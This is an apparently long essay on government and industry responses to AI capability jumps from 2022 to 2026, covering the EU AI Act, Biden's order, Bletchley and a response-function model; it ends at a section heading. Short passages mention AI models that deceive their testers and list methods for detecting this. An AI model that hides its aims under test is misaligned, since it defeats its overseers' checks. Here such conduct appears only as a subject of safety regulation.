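# How governments and AI developers reacted to jumps in AI capability, 2022 to 2026, and what forecasters can calibrate from the record

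## What a response function is, and why this record is used to estimate one

In forecasts of risk from artificial intelligence, a response function is a rule stating how much regulation or caution follows from a given event or level of perceived risk. Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe relies on one, if only implicitly, because the danger depends partly on what governments, companies and the public do as AI systems grow more capable. Many forecasters assumed they would do nothing. In a reply to Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), an essay about this omission, a commenter named JWS pointed to two well-known models from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. "Bio Anchors" estimates when transformative AI will become affordable to train, and "A Compute-Centric Framework" estimates how fast AI will then progress. Neither accounts for political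 responses, a limitation JWS wanted both to state "in glowing neon letters".

Until recently, forecasters estimating how societies would respond to advances in AI had only analogies, such as the regulation of drugs or nuclear power. In the four years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, governments and AI developers reacted to a series of advances and sometimes reversed their reactions. This record is short and covers only a handful of large events, but it is the only direct evidence of how societies respond to AI.

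### Sleepwalk bias and the inattentive humanity

In 2016, Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes on effective altruism, gave the name "sleepwalk bias" to the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. Schubert's examples included Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, and the Y2K computer bug, which might have caused a catastrophe if people had not fixed it.

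Schubert blamed the bias partly on the fact that extending a trend takes less thought than working out who will act to change it, and partly on confusion between predictions and warnings. "Disaster will come unless someone acts" does little to motivate people, because they expect someone to act. People who want action therefore drop the condition and simply predict disaster, so anyone who treats their words as a forecast will be too pessimistic.

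Schubert offered this as one consideration to weigh against others. Readers replied that the examples were skewed towards disasters that people had averted. Fisheries had collapsed and the climate had warmed despite ample warning, and nobody had counted the outcomes in a representative sample of warnings. Schubert later added that sleepwalking is likelier where people cannot see the disaster in time, or cannot act once they do, and guessed that forecasters are poor at telling such cases from the rest. This makes the dispute more tractable, because forecasters can check the record to see whether humanity has sleepwalked over AI, even though the general question is close to unanswerable.

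Barnett took up the argument on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and on the opening day of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Barnett criticized the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise that people will pass no substantial safety rules unless a small group of worried researchers takes drastic action. One example was a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had already objected to the comparison, arguing that oil spills are a familiar kind of accident, while harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would make people fear the next case.

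Barnett traced the assumption to a picture of how advanced AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, had described a small team secretly building a system that learns to improve itself and outstrips everyone within weeks or hours. In 2017 Yudkowsky also argued that there would be no "fire alarm", an event after which everyone knows that everyone else thinks it is time to act. If AI arrived this way, it makes sense to expect a passive society, because people would have nothing to react to until it was too late. By 2023 Barnett thought this picture very unlikely, because capability was rising noticeably over years, in products that millions of people could try.

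Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable and the public grew more afraid of losing control of it. Barnett cited events from 2023: the executive order, the summit, a statement on extinction risk by leading scientists, hearings in Congress and an open letter asking for a pause. These all happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. When questioned, Barnett stressed that the claim was about the trajectory of regulation and did not imply that the 2023 measures were sufficient.

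The essay also contained a number. Barnett gave a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception here covers a model that behaves well under test while pursuing some other aim. A developer might look for it by

- placing the model in a simulation,
- altering its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to get it "drunk" and then interrogating it,
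- having a second model act as lie detector, or
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

If transformative AI arrives before 2035, Barnett's range rises to 75 to 94%.

In December 2026 the forecast is a censored observation, meaning that its outcome had not yet occurred when the data were collected. Other forecasters have estimated probabilities for similar questions. A market on whether the US would have rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035 stood at 82% in early 2026, as listed on Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. The figure was 45% on Metaculus' *Mandatory GCR-focused evals for AI systems*, which has a harder condition: accredited bodies must evaluate certain systems for global catastrophic risk. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a single paragraph in a reporting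 rule might count as a "mechanism".

Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should focus on the quality of regulation and put less effort into public campaigns for regulation of any kind. The cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Congress passed it with strong bipartisan support, and it banned bypassing copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright.

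### What the critics replied

Several readers replied that advocates had worked to bring about the response of 2023. Ulrik Horn pointed to a ranking of think tanks that placed two institutes concerned with extinction risk above Chatham House on AI policy, and suggested that politicians might pay less attention if such groups lost their funding. Another commenter noted that China had regulated recommendation algorithms, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act, before concern about extinction was widespread, but granted that this concern had influenced key provisions of Biden's order. Advocacy may therefore have shaped the content of the rules more than it created demand for them. Either way, a response function fitted to these years includes the effects of the advocates' work.

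Others warned that the trend could reverse. One commenter said that the order might bring fewer resources than people hoped, that a Republican president might undo much of it, and that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, the summit's host, might lose office to someone less interested. Both governments changed within fifteen months.

The most sceptical replies questioned whether the government moves had much substance. Habryka and Soares (2023), in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, agreed that governments were setting up institutions to measure AI and attaching the word "safety" to many things, but that no one had yet put a real constraint on a developer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, still expected perhaps ten extra years, because he thought modern states are good at slowing things down even when they aim badly. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research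 Institute, replied that a regulator usually needs decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to go from requiring paperwork to making something effectively illegal. He compared the moves to the Uranium Committee, the slow American body that preceded the Manhattan Project, as first steps that sometimes lead to further action but often do not.

The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* (2023), from outside this circle, was just as critical, describing the summit as "Good optics, less substance". Barnett's defenders could correctly point out that the new British AI Safety Institute planned tests for models that deceive their operators. At the time, as a commenter observed, nobody had empirical evidence of a model doing so in the sense that researchers feared.

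### Terms

A trigger is the event that observers say caused a response, such as a product launch, a warning or an incident. Many triggers are capability jumps, which are marked rises in what the best AI systems can do. A jump is dated from the announcement or release.

Measured risk is the danger shown by tests of a model, such as tests of its ability to hack or to help make a biological weapon. Perceived risk is how dangerous the public or decision makers think a model is, whatever the tests show. Perceived risk was ahead of measured risk in the British plan to test for deception. The opposite happens when nobody with power learns of a worrying test result.

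Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public, the press or officials, and it can be low while concern is high. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* argues that people mostly care about the dangers of AI but are not paying attention, so an open letter or a minor incident may move policy without a catastrophe. Concern does not become law by itself. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed progress. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this figure with a federal policy of clearing barriers for the industry.

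Lag is the time from trigger to response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that officials in a crisis tend to choose whatever is already drafted and looks easy, so lag depends partly on whether somebody has a proposal ready. Decay is the weakening, repeal or non-enforcement of a response over time. In the United States, it can happen through preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state law. Response strength is how far a measure constrains behaviour, and measuring it requires a scale.

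### The response ladder

The scale is a ranking with five rungs, from weakest to strongest.

1. Statement. In May 2023 scientists and executives signed a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), described signing it without believing that AI threatens human extinction. A text at this level commits its signatories to very little.
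2. Voluntary commitment. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models for security before release. A developer's safety framework belongs here too: a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
3. Executive directive. Biden's order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. This one aimed at future frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.
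4. Binding law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty hinges on one definition, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out, so even a law can constrain less than its rung suggests.
5. Enforcement that stops or changes a release. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend access by any foreign national to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

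The top rung of the ladder could reasonably be defined differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts when a government would restrict the release of an AI system, and the median forecast was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The June directive came shortly after the survey closed. The institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released the models, but the ladder does because the directive changed who could use them.

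The ranking can also understate a measure's effect, because it orders measures by how binding they are. A company's own decision to hold back a model sits on the second rung, yet Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 kept it from the public more surely than most laws have.

### A simple equation

One formula is enough to hold these terms together:

$$R(t) = \sum_i P(t) \times k \times S_i \times \exp\left(-\frac{t - t_i - L}{T}\right)$$

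The response at time $t$ is a sum over past triggers, scaled by $P(t)$, the receptivity of those in power at that moment. Each trigger $i$, which occurs at time $t_i$, counts only once $t$ has passed $t_i + L$, where $L$ is the lag. Its contribution is its perceived size $S_i$ multiplied by a constant $k$, which sets how strongly the society reacts, and by a factor that starts at 1 when the response arrives and shrinks from then on. $P(t)$ scales old responses as well as new ones because a new government can dismantle what its predecessor built.

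Suppose $T$, the decay time, is 12 months. A response then falls to about 37% of its initial strength after a year, and its half-life is 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 months. Take a trigger of size 10 in month 0, with a lag of 3 months and both $k$ and $P$ equal to 1. The response starts at 10 in month 3, then falls to 5 shortly after month 11 and to 3.7 by month 15. A second trigger of the same size in month 12 takes effect in month 15 and raises the total to 13.7. If an election has halved $P$ by then, the total is 6.8.

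These symbols can express the positions in the 2023 dispute. Forecasters with sleepwalk bias set $k$ near zero. Barnett expected $S_i$ to grow with capability, fast enough to outpace decay. The commenter's worry about elections concerned $P$, and Soares doubted that any likely $R$ would be large enough to matter.

The formula is crude in ways that affect how to read the record. A statute keeps its full effect until someone repeals, delays or ignores it, so smooth decay can only describe an average over many measures. The ladder ranks responses by strength but doesn't give the distances between rungs, so any numerical $R$ depends on a choice of weights. The formula also has no negative term, so a competition shock (an advance by a rival that officials read as a threat to their lead rather than a danger from the technology) can enter only by lowering $P$. Worse, different causes can produce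 the same numbers. A fall from 10 to 3.7 in a year fits steady receptivity with a 12-month decay time, but it fits equally well if the response never decays and the government's receptivity drops to about a third.

### The main dates

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 30 May 2023: Scientists and executives publish the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim rules on generative AI take effect.
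- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at the Bletchley Park summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
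- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower frontier AI law.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from general release.
- 12 June 2026: The US government suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on slowing automated AI development.

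## ChatGPT's launch compared with larger later advances

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it could do little that existing models could not. Yet officials reacted more strongly in the months after its launch than in the months after the launches of several later, far more capable models. If that comparison holds up, forecasters cannot predict official reactions from capability alone.

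### What was new in November 2022

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for conversation. Obsolete's August 2025 essay *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* traces the model back to GPT-3, released in May 2020, and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, released in January 2022. When ChatGPT launched, developers could already use such models through a paid programming interface. OpenAI also had a far more capable unreleased model, which it released in March 2023 as GPT-4.

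The new part was access, because anyone could now use ChatGPT for free on a web page. It had over a million users within five days, according to TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023). Within two months it had 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023).

Politicians noticed ChatGPT quickly. Congressman Ted Lieu proposed a resolution calling for AI regulation and had ChatGPT write it. In mid-March 2023 the British government announced a task force on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave ChatGPT as the example. Stanford HAI wrote that month that interest in policy was growing but concrete action lagged behind.

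### Italy's ban

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed the first concrete restriction, ordering OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used existing emergency powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, say the breach and months of heavy media coverage prompted the investigation.

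The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. On 12 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, most due by 30 April: a clear privacy notice, an age check, and ways for people to correct or delete their data or object to its use. DW reported the service's return on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

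The order came only four months after ChatGPT's launch and belongs on the top rung of the response ladder. But the danger it addressed had almost nothing to do with capability, because a much weaker chatbot with the same data practices would have broken the same rules.

Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the Garante had lost the power to decide the case when Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that this had been the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe.

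### The general-purpose chapter of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with duties that depended on how people used a system. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. This left no clear place for a model with thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, was among those who pointed out the gap in August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, an article from the institute in Tech Policy Press.

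On 6 December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position with a new title on general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. That was six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the launch to have inspired the text. In the institute's view, ChatGPT made an already known problem "politically impossible to ignore".

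The later negotiations are consistent with that view. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead, and talks stalled. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU, reported that negotiators resolved the issue in the first 22 hours of the final round and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Negotiators agreed on the whole Act on the night of 8 December.

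The resulting chapter places basic duties, such as technical documentation, on providers of all general-purpose models. It adds a category for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, since it covers models not yet built.

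Negotiators reached agreement on the EU AI Act 53 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025, 32 months after the launch. The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. ChatGPT probably did more to strengthen the chapter on general-purpose models than to get it included.

### Measuring the later jumps

Comparing ChatGPT with its successors requires a scale that covers several years. A single benchmark rarely does, because models approach full marks and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from 59 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

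$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_b\,(C_m - D_b))}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with both.

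Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. The essay *General capability* points out that the equal spacing depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

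The current index excludes models from before 2023 because the data are sparse, so the GPT-3.5 value below comes from an earlier version of the index, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The other values come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Each gain is measured against the best earlier model from any developer.

| Launch | Date | ECI (90% interval) | Gain | Public attention | Policy response within six months |
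|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) for GPT-3.5 | About 0 | 1 million users in five days; 100 million a month within two months | Italy's ban; British task force; extinction statement |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 7.2 (earlier version) | No separate user count; firms such as Morgan Stanley and Duolingo adopted it at once | Italy's ban; extinction statement; White House commitments; China's interim rules |
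| o1 | 12 September 2024 (preview); December 2024 (full) | 135.8 (132.2–139.3); 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 5.8, then 6.0 | No separate user count; interest mainly among specialists | No known new rule in response; SB 1047 veto and revocation of Biden's order |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 (announced in December 2024) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2.4 | No separate user count; interest mainly among specialists | No known new rule in response; SB 53 was already under way |
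| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 2.5 | No separate user count; wide and mostly disappointed press coverage | No known new rule in response; SB 53 was already under way |

Attention is the hardest part to compare. The later models were released in a product people already used, so they did not produce a wave of new users to count.

The gains for o3 and GPT-5 look small partly because releases had become more frequent. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the median leader since has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, about three times the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the wide interval for GPT-3.5 makes that ratio uncertain.

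Policy and capability also moved at different times. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, when Biden issued his order and the Bletchley summit took place. It rose by 20 points in the eleven months from the eve of o1's release to GPT-5, while the American government was withdrawing rules. A lag could explain some of this, since officials in late 2023 may still have been reacting to GPT-4, but it doesn't easily explain why the jumps of late 2024 led to so little policy response in the following year.

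### Why ChatGPT and GPT-4 cannot be separated

GPT-4 arrived 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and almost every policy in the first two rows of the table came after both, so the timing doesn't show which release prompted them. Obsolete argues that GPT-4 mattered more to insiders, because it was the first model that seemed useful for much and because the warnings from leading researchers followed it. Italy's order came 16 days after GPT-4, but it concerned ChatGPT's handling of data. Policy databases recorded a rise in regulatory events per month in 2023, but that could also have been a response to either release.

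With a decay time of 12 months in the response function, ChatGPT's contribution has shrunk to about 75% of its initial strength by the time GPT-4's begins. From then on both shrink at the same rate, and the total depends only on 0.75 × $S_1$ + $S_2$, where $S_1$ is the perceived size of ChatGPT and $S_2$ that of GPT-4. The total would be 10 if ChatGPT had size 10 and GPT-4 had size 2.5, but also if ChatGPT had size 0 and GPT-4 had size 10. Only data from the 15 weeks between the launches could distinguish these cases, and those weeks contain little besides hearings, proposals and announcements, so a forecaster should treat the two launches as one trigger.

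### GPT-5 as evidence of a slowdown

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations for GPT-5 by comparing it to a PhD-level adviser on any topic, but the launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that OpenAI published misleading performance graphs and imposed usage limits. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning. *New Scientist* wrote that the model's "modest gains" suggested that progress was slowing, and the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI had stopped improving.

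Much of the evidence for a slowdown came from tests that left little room for improvement. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks showed a slowdown, he named two, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 a few points more. After GPT-4, no model could have gained another 42 points. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of programming, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

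Time horizons have no such ceiling. Epoch AI calculated a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 34 months, and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took 29. The doubling time therefore fell slightly, from about 6.6 to 6.2 months. The best ECI score had also risen another 12.5 points by June 2026 rather than reaching a plateau.

GPT-5 looked like a small step because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3, as TheZvi pointed out at the time in *GPT-5*. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the same progress might have seemed dramatic.

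Officials used the disappointment with GPT-5 anyway. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, remarked on how widely talk of GPT-5's "failure" had spread in Washington. Obsolete also linked the disappointment to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July, before the launch, that the government would grant the licences. The administration had been undoing its predecessor's AI policy since January, so GPT-5's reception probably gave it a new argument for its position more than it changed that position.

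### Why the response did not follow capability

Direct personal experience is the best-supported explanation. GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 in Epoch's data, and governments showed no sign of reacting to it for eight months. They reacted once OpenAI made a similar model available to everyone, which changed access far more than capability. The explanation also fits o1, since only paying subscribers could use the preview, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI offered to free users from the start.

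Fading novelty could explain the public's reaction to GPT-5. In 2022 most users had never talked with a capable machine, but by 2025 they were comparing each model with one they had used the week before. Together, personal experience and novelty describe the public's reactions up to 2025 well. Neither would have predicted officials' alarm in April 2026 over Mythos, a model the public could not use.

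Obsolete also suggests that o1 and o3 met with silence because their gains were in mathematics, programming and science, where only experts could see them. This is plausible for the public but less so for governments, which by then employed experts. The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its full release. Officials also reacted strongly in January 2025 to DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model about three points below o1 on the index, so they could notice this kind of advance when a rival made it.

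The EU may have adopted fewer new measures after later advances because by September 2024 it already had a law in force whose compute threshold would cover new models automatically, which left officials little reason to start another. If that is the reason, counting new measures understates the EU's response to later jumps, because part of it was already in place. This explanation doesn't fit the United States, where the government removed rules in the months after o1 and put nothing comparable in their place.

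Existing law explains how quickly Italy acted and what its order covered, but not why later models met less resistance, since the GDPR still applied when they came out. The main lesson for forecasters is that applying an existing law can take much less time than agreeing on a new one. Italy issued its order ten days after a data breach, while the EU took more than a year after ChatGPT's launch to agree on a new law, even though a draft already existed.

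## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the policies that followed

Between March and May 2023, scientists and AI executives issued a series of public warnings that future models might help people build weapons or might escape human control. Italy's ban had not addressed these dangers, but by the end of the year Britain and the United States had policies aimed at them. Governments adopted several of the weaker measures that the scientists and executives had asked for, but none of the strongest.

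### What the warnings asked for

The first warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

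The pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for was narrower than it sounded. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The letter also listed slower measures, such as a dedicated regulator, liability for harm, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and no leading developer went on to pause.

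At the start of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that he had some regrets about his life's work. His departure mattered because of who he was, and he made no formal request when he announced it.

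On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He went further in person, agreeing with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should issue licences and be able to take them away (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency and wanted rules for risky uses instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported a new agency. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

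The one-sentence statement of 30 May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged. The statement proposed no policy. Its aim, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion" of risks that people found difficult to raise. Because the organizers were trying to draw attention to these risks, the number of laws that followed is a poor measure of their success.

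### The White House commitments

On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out. They would

- test models internally and externally before release,
- share information about risks with governments and each other,
- protect unreleased model weights from theft,
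- let outsiders report vulnerabilities,
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content,
- publish their models' capabilities and limits,
- research risks to society, and
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These voluntary commitments are the second rung of the response ladder. They were not legally binding, and at first they covered no model on the market because they applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024.

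Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the sixteen companies had kept their eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each company had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero on it.

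These scores measure disclosure, so they are a lower bound on compliance. The score for securing model weights is probably the least reliable, since a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. But outsiders had little other evidence, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues also could not tell which companies had changed their behaviour and which had promised what they were already doing. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), welcomed the promises as a first step that had to lead to binding rules.

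### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October was on the third rung (executive directive). It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks in eight policy areas (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*). Most of the tasks were to write guidance, plans or reports, so the order mainly bound the government. However, one provision placed a direct duty on AI developers.

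Under section 4.2(a), companies developing or intending to develop certain powerful "dual-use" models had to report to the Commerce Department. According to Pillsbury, the reports had to cover training, security measures and the results of all red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Separately, owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

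Until the department set its own definition, the duty on general-purpose models began at 10^26 operations. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who put this above every model trained up to then, with GPT-4 just below it. The number is easier to picture next to another in the order. In its rules on foreign customers of American cloud services, the official text in the Federal Register (2023) refers to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the threshold in

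$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

at full speed, and in about a month at a more realistic 40% of it.

The government based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) quotes the relevant section, which grants "authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of the country's industrial base. This power let the government demand information from a company, but not require the company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The cloud rules needed a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as Biden (2023) explained in a message to Congress. Experts told TIME that the president had gone as far as he could without new legislation.

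The safety section also ordered studies of whether AI could help people make biological and other weapons, and a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. One measure reached beyond the AI industry by directing agencies that fund biology to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

The government carried out part of this. The Commerce Department began to demand reports from developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reporting that September. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

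### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Officials from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The declaration's 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, recognized that frontier AI poses particular risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that they needed to work together on them. The declaration was a statement, the weakest kind of policy response. The British hosts had argued over whether to invite China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less.

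Governments and developers also made a voluntary commitment to work together on testing models. The British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies, and researchers found that many fell short of the government's own list of best practices. TIME reported that no company let testers check the data used to train its models. The participants met again in Seoul six months later, as they had promised. There they received a draft of the scientific report on AI safety that they had commissioned at Bletchley, and companies made further voluntary commitments.

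Britain turned its existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with £100 million. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. Both were created by executive action, and neither could compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. They still got access to models, including o1, which they tested. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that the British one worked as quickly as a start-up. Among that autumn's policies, the institutes are probably the clearest case of a government doing what it had announced.

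### Requests and results

| Request | Who made it | What governments and companies had adopted by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training beyond GPT-4, by moratorium if necessary | Pause letter | Nothing |
| Licences to develop and release powerful models | Altman | Nothing; US developers had to report but needed no approval |
| New regulator for AI | Pause letter, Altman | Nothing; the safety institutes had no power over releases |
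| Liability for harm caused by AI | Pause letter | Nothing new in these policies |
| Auditing and certification | Pause letter | An order to prepare guidance and benchmarks for audits |
| Watermarking | Pause letter | A company promise, and an order to draft guidance |
| Tracking of powerful models and computing clusters | Pause letter | The reporting duties in Biden's order |
| Higher priority for extinction risk | May statement | A declaration on frontier risks, and institutes to study them |

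Governments agreed to collect information but rejected every measure that would have let them stop a model. In the United States, this was largely because only Congress could have created a licensing system. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice were still calling for one in a joint letter published on 25 October.

Sunak had a majority in Parliament and chose not to use it, so the law does not explain the British result. Shortly before the summit he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", then added that Britain would not "rush to regulate" something it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government accepted that all countries would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable models, but proposed none. Labour promised such requirements in its 2024 manifesto and had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues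 wrote in 2025.

### The charge of panic and the charge of tactics

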